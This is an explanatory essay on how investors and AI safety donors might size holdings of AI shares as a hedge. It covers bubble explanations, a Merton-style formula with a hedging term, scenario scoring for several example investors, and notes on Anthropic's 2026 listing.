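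Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* lists three things that may distort profits: unsustainable cash flow, aggressive accounting and circular financing. In circular financing, a chip maker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. Accounting choices also matter, since a company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years instead of four reports about $8 billion more profit in the first year. If the chips wear out or become obsolete after four years, the company has only postponed that cost.

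### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Past returns help little. If the true difference in return between AI shares and another investment is 2 points a year, with a yearly volatility of 25 points, an investor would need about 600 years of data to detect it reliably. Opposite explanations can also imply similar returns in years without a leap in AI. With a p of 0.5%, Chen's AI shares earn 8.6% in such years, less than the safe asset. In Wachter and Wachter's last case, shares earn about 4% in years without a boom, slightly less than the safe rate.

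Other data could be more useful. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation of high prices | Safe real rates as AI prospects improve | Shareholders' consumption after AI advances | What buyers expect from AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging against displacement | Fall | Falls | Low returns |
| A boom that shareholders share | Rise | Rises | High returns |
| Temporary optimism | Rise during the build-up | Falls at first, as investors fund the build-up | Higher returns than they will get |

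The fall in bond yields around major releases of closed models fits the hedging explanation best, but it isn't decisive, partly because yields rose around open releases. Wachter and Wachter estimate that safer government debt could also offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in safe rates that their model predicts.

Shareholders' spending records would provide a more direct test. Researchers could compare their consumption with that of AI founders and early employees as AI advances, much as Gârleanu and colleagues compared generations. If ordinary shareholders' consumption fell in absolute terms, the hedging explanation would look much stronger. A survey could also ask people who buy AI shares what returns they expect. Few buyers who expected 15% a year could be accepting a low return in exchange for insurance.

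The best evidence about a bubble would come from AI companies' customers. Storm's case would weaken if those customers kept paying for AI out of their own profits or savings, and if revenue covered the cost of chips over their true working lives. High chip rents are weaker evidence against a bubble, because some companies that rent chips pay with money from investors who may be too optimistic.

### The return a buyer should assume

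Suppose other shares will earn 8% a year after inflation, roughly what Wachter and Wachter assume for the market. If hedging explains the price of AI shares, Chen's model suggests they will earn about 5.5% to 6%. If shareholders will benefit from the boom, AI shares should earn between 8.5% and 10% while AI is still a limited part of the economy. The 8.5% to 10% is an average that includes rare booms, so most buyers who held the shares for only a few years would earn less.

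If AI shares are too expensive, the return depends on the size and timing of the correction. Suppose their prices fall by 30% relative to profits. A fall spread over ten years would reduce an 8% annual return to about 4%. Over five years, the buyer would earn less than 1% a year.

Someone who thought hedging, a shared boom and a ten-year correction equally likely would expect a return of about 6.4%. The weights are a guess, but the example shows why an investor shouldn't assume that AI shares will beat the market just because AI is likely to succeed. An investor without a strong view could reasonably start by assuming that AI shares will return a percentage point or two less than other shares.

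An investor's situation can differ from that of the shareholders who set the price. Suppose most shareholders would get richer in an AI boom, but a clerk would lose her job. AI shares would give her both the high return those shareholders demand and insurance against losing her wages.

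## Calculating how much to hold

A clerk with good reason to own AI shares still has to decide whether to put 5% or 50% of her savings into them. The covariance rule covers only the next dollar. For one risky asset, the point at which she should stop buying is approximately

share of wealth = (μ + c) ÷ (γ × σ²)

Here μ is the asset's expected excess return, σ is its volatility, γ is the investor's risk aversion, and c is the covariance of the return with the logarithm of the value of money. Merton (1969) studied the problem in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, but without c. The solution without c, μ ÷ (γ × σ²), is called the Merton share, and advisers still use it. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2026) bases its advice on the Merton share and describes a spreadsheet for ordinary savers, by James Choi of Yale and his students, that does the same.

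### Deriving the formula

Call the investor's wealth W and the value of money V. V covers everything that makes a dollar more or less useful except the investor's own investment gains, which W already covers. The investor wants the highest average of

V × W^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

so an extra dollar is worth V × W^(−γ). Suppose W and V are both lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. Neither can then reach zero, so the investor has to leave out futures where money is worthless before estimating anything.

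Let f be the share of wealth in the risky asset and r the return on cash. Over a year, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by about

r + fμ − ½f²σ²

The last term is there because volatility slows compound growth. A 30% gain followed by a 30% loss leaves an investor 9% poorer. The logarithm of wealth varies around its average with a standard deviation of fσ.

The logarithm of V × W^(1−γ) is log V + (1−γ) × log W, which also follows a bell curve. As in the interest-rate equation, the average of the quantity itself is then e raised to the power of the mean plus half the variance. The terms in the mean that depend on f are (1−γ)(fμ − ½f²σ²). Those in half the variance are ½(1−γ)²f²σ² and (1−γ)fc. Adding them up and dividing by 1−γ leaves

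f(μ + c) − ½γf²σ²

The best f maximizes this expression. The expression's slope with respect to f is μ + c − γfσ², which is zero when f equals (μ + c) ÷ (γσ²).

The expression also gives the guaranteed yearly return above cash that the investor would value as much as the risky holding.

Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* works through the version without c and shows that the formula is close to exact for an investor who chooses a share once and doesn't rebalance. The formula is exact for an investor who rebalances constantly and whose assets never jump in price.

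### A worked example

Suppose AI shares have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 30%, and γ is 2. If log V has a standard deviation of 50% and a correlation of 0.3 with the return, c is 0.3 × 30% × 50%, or 4.5%.

| Excess return | Correlation with log V | Yearly standard deviation of log V | c | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | Any | 0 | 28% |
| 5% | +0.3 | 50% | 4.5% | 53% |
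| 5% | −0.3 | 50% | −4.5% | 3% |
| 5% | +0.3 | 15% | 1.35% | 35% |
| 0% | +0.3 | 50% | 4.5% | 25% |

In the last row, the investor expects AI shares to earn no more than cash but still puts a quarter of their wealth into them, purely as a hedge.

Few people have an intuition for the standard deviation of log V. At 50%, the value of a dollar rises or falls by a factor of about 1.65 in a typical year, and by a factor of nearly 5 over ten years if the yearly changes are unrelated. At 15%, the ten-year factor is only 1.6. It is easier to estimate the ten-year factor first and work backwards. Someone who thinks a dollar could easily be three times as useful in ten years, or a third as useful, can divide the natural logarithm of 3 by the square root of 10. This gives a standard deviation of 35% a year and, with a correlation of 0.3, a share of 45%.

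Elm Wealth (2017) points out that the return, μ, must be the arithmetic mean, the simple average of yearly returns. Investors often quote the geometric mean, the steady rate that compounds to the same final wealth, which is lower by about half the variance. With a volatility of 30%, the gap is 4.5 percentage points. An investor who entered a compound excess return of 0.5% instead of the matching average of 5% would calculate a share of 3% instead of 28%.

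"Wealth" in the formula includes secure future income because, as Johns Hopkins University notes, a riskless income works like a lump sum of equal value. A retired couple with $300,000 in savings and a safe pension worth another $300,000 should apply the 28% to $600,000, which puts about $167,000, or 56% of their savings, in AI shares. When income includes wages that AI threatens, the problem no longer has a simple solution. The formula can only approximate one by treating the loss of wages as a rise in V.

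Higher volatility reduces the amount to hold as a hedge by less than the amount to hold for return. If σ doubles to 60%, the part of the share due to the 5% excess return falls by three-quarters, from 28% to 7%. The part due to hedging only halves, from 25% to 12.5%, because each dollar in a more volatile asset also provides more protection.

### Choosing among several assets

The example so far offers a choice between AI shares and cash, but most investors can also buy an index fund. With many assets, the formula becomes

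shares = (1 ÷ γ) × Σ⁻¹ × (μ + c)

where μ and c are now lists with one entry for each asset, and Σ is the table of the assets' variances and covariances with each other. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, allows for the overlap between assets. At the best mix, each asset's excess return plus its c equals γ times its covariance with the whole portfolio. If one asset offers more than that, the investor should buy more of it. *CRRA Portfolio Choice with Two Risky Assets* derives the case with two risky assets and no c.

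Suppose an index fund has an excess return of 4%, a volatility of 16% and a correlation of 0.7 with the AI shares. With γ at 2 and no hedging motive, the best portfolio is 82% in the index fund and about −3% in AI shares. The earlier 28% holding in AI shares is no longer worthwhile because the index fund provides most of the same return with less risk. Now suppose log V has a standard deviation of 50% and a correlation of 0.3 with AI shares and 0.2 with the index fund. The best portfolio becomes 79% in the index fund and 23% in AI shares, with a little borrowing. For someone who already owns a diversified fund, almost the only reasons to hold extra AI shares are the hedge and a belief that the market has underpriced them.

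### Dickens's estimates for donors

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who writes about investing for donors, published a model of this kind in April 2022. It has two assets. One is the portfolio an ordinary investor would choose, with an excess return of 8% and a volatility of 18%. The other is a pure hedge with the same volatility and no excess return, such as oil shares bought with money from selling an index fund short. V rises in proportion to a "mission target", which could be carbon dioxide in the air or progress in AI. The best holding of the hedge is

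correlation × volatility of the target ÷ (γ × volatility of the hedge)

This is the formula above with μ at zero, because c is the correlation times both volatilities and one of them cancels against σ².

Dickens expressed the results as the hedge's share of the two holdings combined. The share ranged from 1.7%, when the correlation was 0.25 and the target varied by 3% a year, to 29%, when the correlation was 0.9 and the target varied by 20%. Risk aversion (γ) didn't affect this share, because it scales both holdings by the same factor, but it greatly affected their size. In the 29% case, a donor with a γ of 2 would hold 124% of their wealth in the ordinary portfolio and 50% in the hedge, and one with a γ of 1.1 would hold 227% and 91%.

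Putting 10% of a portfolio into the hedge asset can mean holding more than 10% in oil shares. In one of Dickens's examples, an ordinary investor holds 90% in an American index fund and 10% in Exxon Mobil. A donor who moves a tenth of that portfolio into the hedge ends up with 71% in the index fund, 19% in Exxon Mobil and 10% in cash, so the donor doesn't have to sell anything short.

The benefit was only 0.01% to 0.3% of expected utility. The derivation above also gives the benefit as a sure return, which is easier to interpret. For a hedge with no excess return, it is the square of the correlation times the square of the target's volatility, divided by 2γ. If γ is 2, Dickens's most favourable case is worth about 0.8% a year. A correlation of 0.3, about the best he later thought a simple basket of AI shares could achieve, is worth 0.09%, or $90 a year on $100,000. The hedge is worth much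 more only if the value of money is far more volatile than the mission targets in the model. If the value of money has a standard deviation of 50%, a correlation of 0.3 is worth 0.56% a year.

Most of these portfolios require borrowing. When Dickens ruled out borrowing, the best holding of the hedge shrank sharply, because every dollar in the hedge had to come out of a portfolio that earned 8%. With a γ of 2 and a target volatility of 20%, the best holding fell from 50% to 13% at a correlation of 0.9, and from 28% to 2% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.25, it was slightly negative.

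### Diversify first

Many donors start with most of their money in one company. Dickens asked what such a donor should do with the first dollar of stock they sell, and found that it nearly always did more good in a diversified portfolio than in a hedge. This held for any reasonable inputs, even when the donor had already diversified half of their wealth.

In August 2022, Dickens applied the model to AI and got a less one-sided answer. Compared with the global market portfolio of shares and bonds, the next dollar did more good in AI shares if AI progress varied by 20% a year and had a correlation of at least 0.25 with the shares. The minimum correlation rose to 0.3 if progress varied by 15%, and to 0.5 if it varied by 10%. Compared with a portfolio of shares chosen for traits associated with high past returns, AI shares did less good even under optimistic assumptions. Dickens thought it 70%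 likely that safety donors should not move their next dollar into a hedge.

Leverage explains much of this. Dickens assumed that the global portfolio would return 5% with a volatility of 9%, that AI shares would return 7% with a volatility of 25%, and that donors could borrow at 2%. Borrowing enough to make the global portfolio as volatile as the AI shares would raise its return to about 10%. Nobody can borrow at 2% now that two-year American government bonds yield nearly 5%. Unless the portfolio's expected return has risen as much as interest rates have, leverage adds much less to returns than it did in 2022, which weakens Dickens's case against hedging.

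Under the April model, donors who can't borrow at all should hedge almost nothing, but Dickens concluded in August that they probably should move some money into AI shares. The results differ because the hedge's assumed return was zero in the first model and higher than the global portfolio's in the second.

### The covariance as a yearly return

Jonathan Harris, founder of the Total Portfolio Project, a research group on investing for donors, uses the term "mission-correlated return" for the covariance divided by the average value of money. For modest changes in the value of money, this is the same as c.

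Harris's estimates from November 2022 are illustrations rather than the result of detailed research.

| Investment | Donor | Mission-correlated return per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | AI safety funder | 1% | 0.4% to 3% |
| SpaceX (hypothetical) | Funder of space governance | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| A risky company that makes up 30% of other donors' wealth | Any donor in effective altruism | −10% | −24% to −2% |

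Harris thought a safety donor with fairly low risk aversion might plausibly hold 20% of their portfolio in AI shares. With a volatility of 25% and a mission-correlated return of 1%, the formula gives a holding of 16% if γ is 1 and 8% if γ is 2. To justify 20% with a γ of 2, the donor would also need to expect an excess return of 1.5% from the shares. So 20% is reasonable for a donor who already considers AI shares a decent investment, but hedging alone justifies less than half of that holding.

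The −10% is the most striking number. It puts a yearly figure on the cost of holding what other donors already hold.

### When prices jump

The derivation assumes that prices move smoothly enough for investors to adjust as they go, but the largest memory and chip shares fell by about 50% in July 2026. If AI shares have a volatility of 30% a year, a typical monthly move is about 9%, and a 50% fall in one month would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve.

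*Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* (Liu, Longstaff and Pan, 2002) adds sudden price jumps to the problem. The paper counts eight months since 1802 in which American shares lost at least 20%, and so models a sudden 25% fall about once every 25 years. For an investor with a γ of 2, the possibility of such a fall reduces the best holding of shares from 2.3 times wealth to 1.9 times, even though the average return is the same. The investor would also never hold more than four times their wealth in shares, however attractive the shares looked, because a 25% fall would then wipe out the investor's wealth. The same reasoning limits holdings of an asset that can halve overnight to twice the investor's wealth.

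Upward jumps reduced the best holding too, if less sharply. With the average return fixed, a rare leap makes an asset riskier without making it more rewarding overall. But Liu and colleagues kept the value of money constant, and an AI investor may expect it to jump together with share prices. Suppose a jump of size J has a yearly chance λ, and multiplies the value of money by k. Adding k to their condition, the best share f solves

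γσ²f = μ − λJ + λJk(1 + fJ)^(−γ)

The table gives the solutions when μ is 5%, γ is 2 and the volatility apart from jumps is 30%.

| Jump in AI shares | Value of money after the jump | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28% |
| Shares double, 2% chance a year | Unchanged | 24% |
| Shares double, 2% chance a year | Triples | 35% |
| Shares fall by 60%, 5% chance a year | Unchanged | 22% |
| Shares fall by 60%, 5% chance a year | Doubles | 8% |

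The last row is the case that AI safety donors fear, in which an accident destroys the value of AI shares just as the work they fund becomes urgent. A 5% yearly chance of such an accident removes most of the reason to own the shares.

Investors also revise their estimates of how likely a crash is. In *Portfolio choice with jumps* (2009), an investor who comes to think jumps are more likely sells risky assets indiscriminately, and beyond a certain point sells them short. In the table's fourth row, raising the yearly chance of a 60% fall from 5% to 10% would lower the average return by three percentage points and the best share to hold from 22% to 8%. An investor who decides after a crash that crashes are more likely could therefore sell most of a hedge when its price is lowest.

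### Borrowing to reach the target

A low γ often produces a share above 100%, which requires borrowing. With γ at 1, the inputs that gave 53% give 106%. Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on cash, so in a range of cases their best choice is to invest everything and borrow nothing. *Optimal investment with insurable background risk and nonlinear portfolio allocation frictions* (2023) solves this problem for an investor who also faces a sudden loss outside the portfolio. The best holding is again the Merton share plus a hedge, calculated as if there were a single interest rate between the cash and borrowing rates.

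Suppose a fund has an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 16%, and an investor with a γ of 1.5 earns 4% on cash. The fund's excess return over cash is 5%, so the formula gives 130%, which would require a loan. But if the loan costs 7%, the excess return on borrowed money is only 2%, and the formula gives 52%. Because this is below 100%, the investor should hold 100% in the fund and not borrow.

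Borrowing creates a worse problem when a hedge takes years to pay off, because the lender can force the investor to sell before it does. Imagine two investors with $100 each who both believe, correctly, that AI shares will triple. One buys $100 of shares and ends up with $300. The other borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. Before the boom, the shares fall by 30%. The borrower now has $140 of shares and a debt of $100, and must sell $60 of shares at the low price because the lender insists on a return to two dollars of shares for each dollar of the borrower's own money. When the shares finally reach three times their original price, the borrower has about $303, before interest. Without the forced sale, it would have been $500. A deeper fall could have wiped out the borrower's money entirely, which nearly happened to the investors in Situational Awareness.

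### Counting the same optimism twice

The formula adds μ and c, so an investor who counts the hedge's value in both will hold far too much. Suppose AI shares have a 20% chance of a boom in which they gain 90%, and otherwise lose 10%. They gain 10% on average. If a dollar is worth three times as much to the investor in the boom as otherwise, the covariance between the shares' return and the value of a dollar, divided by the average value of a dollar, adds about 23 percentage points, for a total of 33%.

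An investor who has been worrying about the boom may feel that its probability is closer to 43%, which is what 20% becomes after weighting each future by the value of a dollar in it. At those odds, the shares gain 33% on average. That figure already includes the whole hedge, so adding c would count it twice. The investor can avoid this by estimating μ first, using the odds they would give if money were equally useful in every future.

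μ may also be lower if Chen is right that demand for insurance has pushed up the price of AI shares, because buyers should then expect a lower return. For example, if other shares earn 8% a year after inflation, AI shares 5.5% and safe assets 3%, then μ is 2.5% and the 53% in the worked example becomes 39%.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from that 53% and changes one input at a time.

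| Input | Starting value | Share with a lower value | Share with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess return | 5% | 36% (at 2%) | 69% (at 8%) |
| Volatility of the shares | 30% | 100% (at 20%) | 34% (at 40%) |
| Risk aversion (γ) | 2 | 106% (at 1) | 26% (at 4) |
| Correlation with log V | 0.3 | 28% (at 0) | 69% (at 0.5) |
| Standard deviation of log V | 50% | 35% (at 15%) | 78% (at 100%) |

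Investors mostly have to guess three of the five inputs, but they can learn something about the other two, volatility and risk aversion. Volatility has a large effect, but investors can estimate it reasonably well from price records and option prices. Risk aversion scales all risky holdings up or down together, and investors can learn something about their own by asking how large a loss they could tolerate.

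The correlation is the hardest input to estimate, because even its sign is in doubt. Ten years of data can't distinguish a correlation of −0.4 from one of 0.8. If log V varies by 50% a year, that range implies anything from a 6% short position to a 94% holding. If log V varies by only 15% a year, it implies a holding of 18% to 48%. So it makes sense to settle first whether the value of money could change by a factor of five in a decade (the 50% case) or only by half (the 15% case). If only by half, there is little reason to research the correlation further.

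The excess return matters just as much, and for donors it may be enough to decide the question. Dickens found that, even with fairly unfavourable assumptions about the hedge, AI shares needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be a better use of the next dollar than the global portfolio. Few people can forecast returns precisely enough to know whether AI shares will do that.

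Holding the wrong share costs ½ × γ × σ² × (error)² of wealth a year, so small mistakes cost little. With a γ of 2 and a volatility of 30%, an error of 10 percentage points costs 0.09% of wealth a year, and an error of 25 points costs 0.56%. Someone who should hold 53% and holds twice that is no better off than if they had stayed in cash. Sudden price jumps and lenders who can demand repayment make it more dangerous to hold too much than too little.

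The share to hold rises linearly with the correlation, so an investor who finds several correlations plausible can use roughly their average. For example, an investor who can't tell whether the correlation is 0.3 or −0.3 would use zero and hold about 28%, the same as an investor who ignores hedging.

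## Testing an allocation on four investors

The position-size formula reduces the future to a few averages and volatilities, so it works poorly for a software engineer whose wages collapse in the same future in which AI shares double. The engineer can check the formula's answer by listing a few possible futures and comparing how much total wealth they would have in each one under different portfolios.

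Adler and Kritzman describe a computerised version of this method in *Mean–variance versus full-scale optimisation*. A program calculates how satisfied an investor would be with each outcome on a list, takes the average, and adjusts the portfolio until the average stops rising. In 2007 they tested it using ten years of hedge fund returns and investors including one who minds losses past a threshold about ten times as much as smaller ones. They chose portfolios using one five-year period and tried them on 1,000 random resamplings of the other. The portfolios kept much of their advantage over those chosen from averages and variances alone.

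They left out investors with the ordinary risk aversion that γ describes, because the two methods give those investors nearly the same answer. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) similarly found that averages and variances work well when returns depart moderately from a bell curve, but may fail when the departure is large. So a list of possible futures is mainly worth the effort when something large can jump, such as a wage, the value of money or the price of the asset.

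### Setting up the list

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose an investor starts with five futures: extinction (10%), abundance (10%), disappointing AI (32%), a boom in which people keep their jobs (32%) and a boom with displacement (16%). Money is useless in the first two, so the investor drops them and divides the other chances by their total, 80%. That leaves 40%, 40% and 20%.

The investor can drop abundance from the list of futures only if they would be rich in it whatever they owned. If everyone received $50 million, doubling savings of $200,000 would raise a person's wealth by 0.4%. Without such a payment, the investor should keep abundance on the list.

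An AI fund multiplies money by 0.5 if AI disappoints, by 1 in the boom with jobs and by 2 in the displacement future. Its average multiple is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. Cash also returns 1, so the fund has no excess return, and the only reason to own it would be as a hedge.

Each portfolio's score is the average natural logarithm of total wealth in millions of dollars, which corresponds to γ = 1. A 0.01 increase in the score is equivalent to having about 1% more wealth in every future.

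### The engineer, the retiree and the laboratory employee

The engineer works outside the AI industry and has $0.2 million in savings. Their future wages are worth $1.5 million if AI disappoints, $1.8 million in the boom with jobs and $0.3 million in the displacement future. The retiree has $1 million and no wages. The laboratory employee has the same wages and savings as the engineer, plus a $1 million stake in an AI company. They can't sell the stake, and its value moves exactly as the fund's does.

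| Investor and where the savings are | Wealth if AI disappoints (40%) | Wealth in boom with jobs (40%) | Wealth in displacement (20%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, cash | $1.7m | $2.0m | $0.5m | 0.351 |
| Engineer, AI fund | $1.6m | $2.0m | $0.7m | 0.394 |
| Retiree, cash | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | 0 |
| Retiree, AI fund | $0.5m | $1.0m | $2.0m | −0.139 |
| Laboratory employee, cash | $2.2m | $3.0m | $2.5m | 0.938 |
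| Laboratory employee, AI fund | $2.1m | $3.0m | $2.7m | 0.935 |

For the engineer with cash, the score is 0.4 × ln 1.7 + 0.4 × ln 2.0 + 0.2 × ln 0.5. Moving everything into the fund costs them $100,000 if AI disappoints, about 6% of what they would have, and gains them $200,000 in the displacement future, when they would otherwise have only $500,000. The move is as good as having 4.4% more wealth in every future, even though the fund earns nothing on average.

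Each dollar moved into the fund has a 40% chance of losing 50 cents and a 20% chance of gaining a dollar. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 20 cents, so the choice depends only on which of the two futures would leave the investor poorer. The engineer should keep buying until they would have the same wealth in both, $1.3 million. That would take $800,000 in the fund, four times their savings. They can't safely borrow that much, so they invest all their savings and stop there.

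The retiree starts out equally rich in all three futures, so any purchase makes them poorer in one future and richer in another without raising their average wealth. Putting everything in the fund is as bad for them as losing 13% of their wealth.

The laboratory employee needs the same $800,000 of protection as the engineer, but their stake already provides $1 million. They are richer in the displacement future than in the disappointing one, so they don't need more protection. Buying the fund harms them only slightly, by about 0.3% of wealth, because their savings are small compared with the stake.

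Wages can behave like such a stake. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*, studied workers whose pay follows company dividends over the long run. A young worker's future wages then resemble shares so closely that the worker should sell a substantial amount of stock short. Suppose an AI researcher with $0.2 million in savings has wages worth $0.9 million, $1.8 million and $3 million in the three futures. Moving the savings into the fund lowers the score by 0.026, even though the researcher owns no AI shares.

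### The foundation

The foundation has $1 million to give away. It believes that, for the same amount available to spend, a dollar does three times as much good in the displacement future as in the others. Its score therefore gives triple weight to the logarithm of wealth in that future. The table also shows its score under the opposite belief, that a dollar does a third as much good there.

| Share in the AI fund | Score if a dollar is worth 3 in displacement | Score if a dollar is worth 1/3 in displacement |
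|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.113 | −0.067 |
| 80% | 0.148 | −0.165 |
| 100% | 0.139 | −0.231 |

With a value of 3, the best holding is 80%. The foundation would then have $1.8 million in the displacement future and $0.6 million if AI disappoints, the same three-to-one ratio as the values of a dollar in those two futures. The continuous formula gives 73%, which is close for a fund that can halve or double. With a value of one-third, the foundation should hold none of the fund, and would sell it short if it could.

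The multiple of three has to account for other donors' wealth. If other donors would be twice as rich in the displacement future and no richer in the other futures, a dollar from this foundation would be worth 1.5 times as much there, instead of three times. The best holding would then drop from 80% to 29%.

### Changing one input at a time

A single score can look more certain than it is, so the next table shows how much the engineer would gain, under different inputs, by moving all their savings from cash into the fund.

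| What changes | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.043 |
| No wages at all in the displacement future | +0.114 |
| Wages worth $0.9m in the displacement future | +0.009 |
| Odds of 39%, 47% and 14% | +0.023 |
| The same odds, but the engineer keeps their job in half of the displacement cases | +0.007 |
| A 25% chance that the fund pays nothing in the displacement future | +0.001 |
| A broad share fund that falls by 38% in the displacement future | −0.026 |

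The wage left after displacement is the most important input and deserves the most thought. In Chen's model, if the loss is severe enough, investors want protection so badly that they would buy more AI shares at any finite price. An engineer who enters a very low wage will get a strong recommendation to buy AI shares, regardless of the other inputs.

The odds of 39%, 47% and 14% come from economists surveyed for the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which asked several groups which description of AI would best fit the world in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists put 47% on moderate progress and 14% on rapid progress, which leaves 39% for something slower. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so slow progress doesn't have to halve the price of an AI fund, and rapid progress doesn't have to put any particular engineer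 out of work. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since.

Even for the rapid case, the median economist expected 59.1% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, down from 62.6% in 2025. Most people would still have jobs, but an engineer who copies the 14% into the displacement column is assuming that rapid progress is certain to ruin them. If they instead assume a 50% chance of keeping their job, at boom wages, most of the gain disappears.

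The chance of disappointment is also uncertain. The asset manager Vanguard puts it at 25% to 30%. If the engineer uses 30% and gives the other ten percentage points to the boom with jobs, the gain rises slightly, to 0.049. But the fund now earns 5% on average, and the retiree should put 20% of their savings into it. The retiree has nothing to hedge, so that purchase is a bet that the fund is cheap. Running the same odds for such an investor is a quick way to separate hedging from betting on the fund's price.

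### When the fund fails in the future it was for

The AI fund might pay nothing in the displacement future because a government seized the companies, or because the gains went to firms the fund didn't own. The table shows the best share of each investor's savings to hold in the fund, for different chances that it pays nothing in that future.

| Chance that the fund pays nothing in displacement | Fund's average payoff per dollar | Engineer's best holding | Foundation's best holding |
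|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | $0.96 | 100% | 46% |
| 25% | $0.90 | 52% | 15% |
| 40% | $0.84 | 0% | 0% |

The foundation cuts its holding much sooner because, if the fund fails, it has only what it kept in cash, while the engineer still has some wages. If the foundation had put everything in the fund, it would have nothing left. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a portfolio that risks this can never be the best one.

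Greater risk aversion also affects the two investors differently. When γ rises to 2, the benefit to the engineer of moving all their savings into the fund rises from the equivalent of 4.4% more wealth in every future to 13.5%, while the foundation's best holding falls from 80% to 39%. The engineer needs money in the displacement future because they would be poor there, and a higher γ makes poverty count for more. The foundation's need comes from its cause and stays at three times regardless of γ, so a higher γ only makes it more cautious.

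A fund can also be a poor choice for the future it is supposed to cover. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo from June 2028 in which companies lay off office workers, the workers stop spending, and the companies respond by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Yet Nvidia reports record revenue, and the economies of Taiwan and South Korea do very well.

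The last row of the engineer's table uses that 38% fall, along with an assumed 10% loss if AI disappoints and an assumed 29% gain in the boom with jobs, so that the fund's average payoff stays at 1. The engineer is then worse off than in cash, because the fund falls when their wages do. An investor who believes in the Citrini future needs a fund of chip makers and data-centre companies, since a broad index fund would leave them worse off.

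People disagree about how likely such a future is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, objects that the memo treats lost wages as gone for good, whereas cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on other things. Fortune (2026) also reports a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities based on current economic data. An investor can still use the story to fill in a payoff they had forgotten, but it is a poor source for the probability of that future.

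### An earlier scenario model for donors

A commenter under Hillebrandt's essay on mission hedging posted a similar model, in which transformative AI comes either soon or late. If it comes soon, AI companies return 20% a year for ten years, which multiplies money about sixfold. If it comes late, they return less than the global market. Their average return is no higher than the market's, so the result doesn't depend on AI being underpriced. The model also assumes that money is ten times as useful if AI comes soon and that the donor has log utility. Under these assumptions, holding AI companies instead of the global market is as good as earning an extra 2% a year.

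Another commenter replied that volatility would eliminate the gain. Suppose the market has a volatility of 15% and a compound return of 5%, and the AI portfolio has the same simple average return but a volatility of 30%. Volatility reduces the compound return by about half the variance each year, so the AI portfolio's compound return is 5% + 1.1% − 4.5%, or 1.6%. Using a return close to that, the commenter calculated a loss of 1.1% a year instead of a gain of 2%, but was only about 60% confident in the calculation.

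The reply is right that a donor with log utility should care about compound returns. But part of the 30% volatility is presumably uncertainty about whether AI comes soon or late, which the two futures already include. Only the volatility within each future should reduce its return. In the retiree's case, for example, the fund's average payoff is 1, and the whole loss of 0.139 in the score comes from the spread between the three futures. Subtracting half the variance as well would roughly double the loss, even though the risk is the same.

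The same commenter found that hedging would be worth an extra 24% a year, even with the lower return, if money were 100 times, rather than ten times, as useful when AI came soon. Both multiples are guesses, and whether hedging is worthwhile depends on which one is used.

The loss of 1.1% also applies to a donor who moves everything into AI companies. The commenter later wrote a program to find the best mix, again with fairly arbitrary inputs, and it put 8.2% in the AI portfolio and 91.8% in the global market. A small holding in AI companies can therefore help a donor who would lose by switching completely. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* considers separately where the next dollar should go and what the ideal portfolio would be.

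### A checklist for reviewing an allocation

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting gains in futures where money is useless | Most of the asset's average return comes from extinction or abundance |
| Leaving out wages or an existing AI stake | The recommended holding stays the same when the investor changes jobs |
| Mistaking a cheap asset for a hedge | An investor with nothing to hedge, like the retiree, would buy it too |
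| Counting the hedge twice | The chance of displacement went up after the investor thought about how useful money would be there |
| Using a forecast for the whole economy as a personal risk | The chance of losing one's job equals a published chance of rapid AI progress |
| Ignoring other donors | The value of a dollar stays the same when their AI shares double |
| Assuming that the asset always pays | No future on the list includes a seizure, a frozen market or the wrong companies winning |
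| Subtracting volatility twice | The investor has lowered each payoff for swings that the list already contains |
| Testing only all or nothing | Nobody has scored a holding of 5% or 10% |
| Risking everything | One future leaves the investor with no wealth at all |
| Trusting a fragile result | The gain turns into a loss when one guess moves within its plausible range |

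## What to do with a large existing stake in an AI company

The laboratory employee in the scenario test couldn't sell their $1 million stake, but many employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could start selling when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They, the founders and the charities that both groups support now have to decide how large a stake in one AI company to keep.

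### The flotation and the company's value

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, so the sale raised about $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold only 2% of those shares, and the company sold the rest. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the total to about $93.5 billion.

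Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal since its IPO. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By early December they had closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). Someone who bought at the first trade was down by a third within about a week and up 7% a week later.

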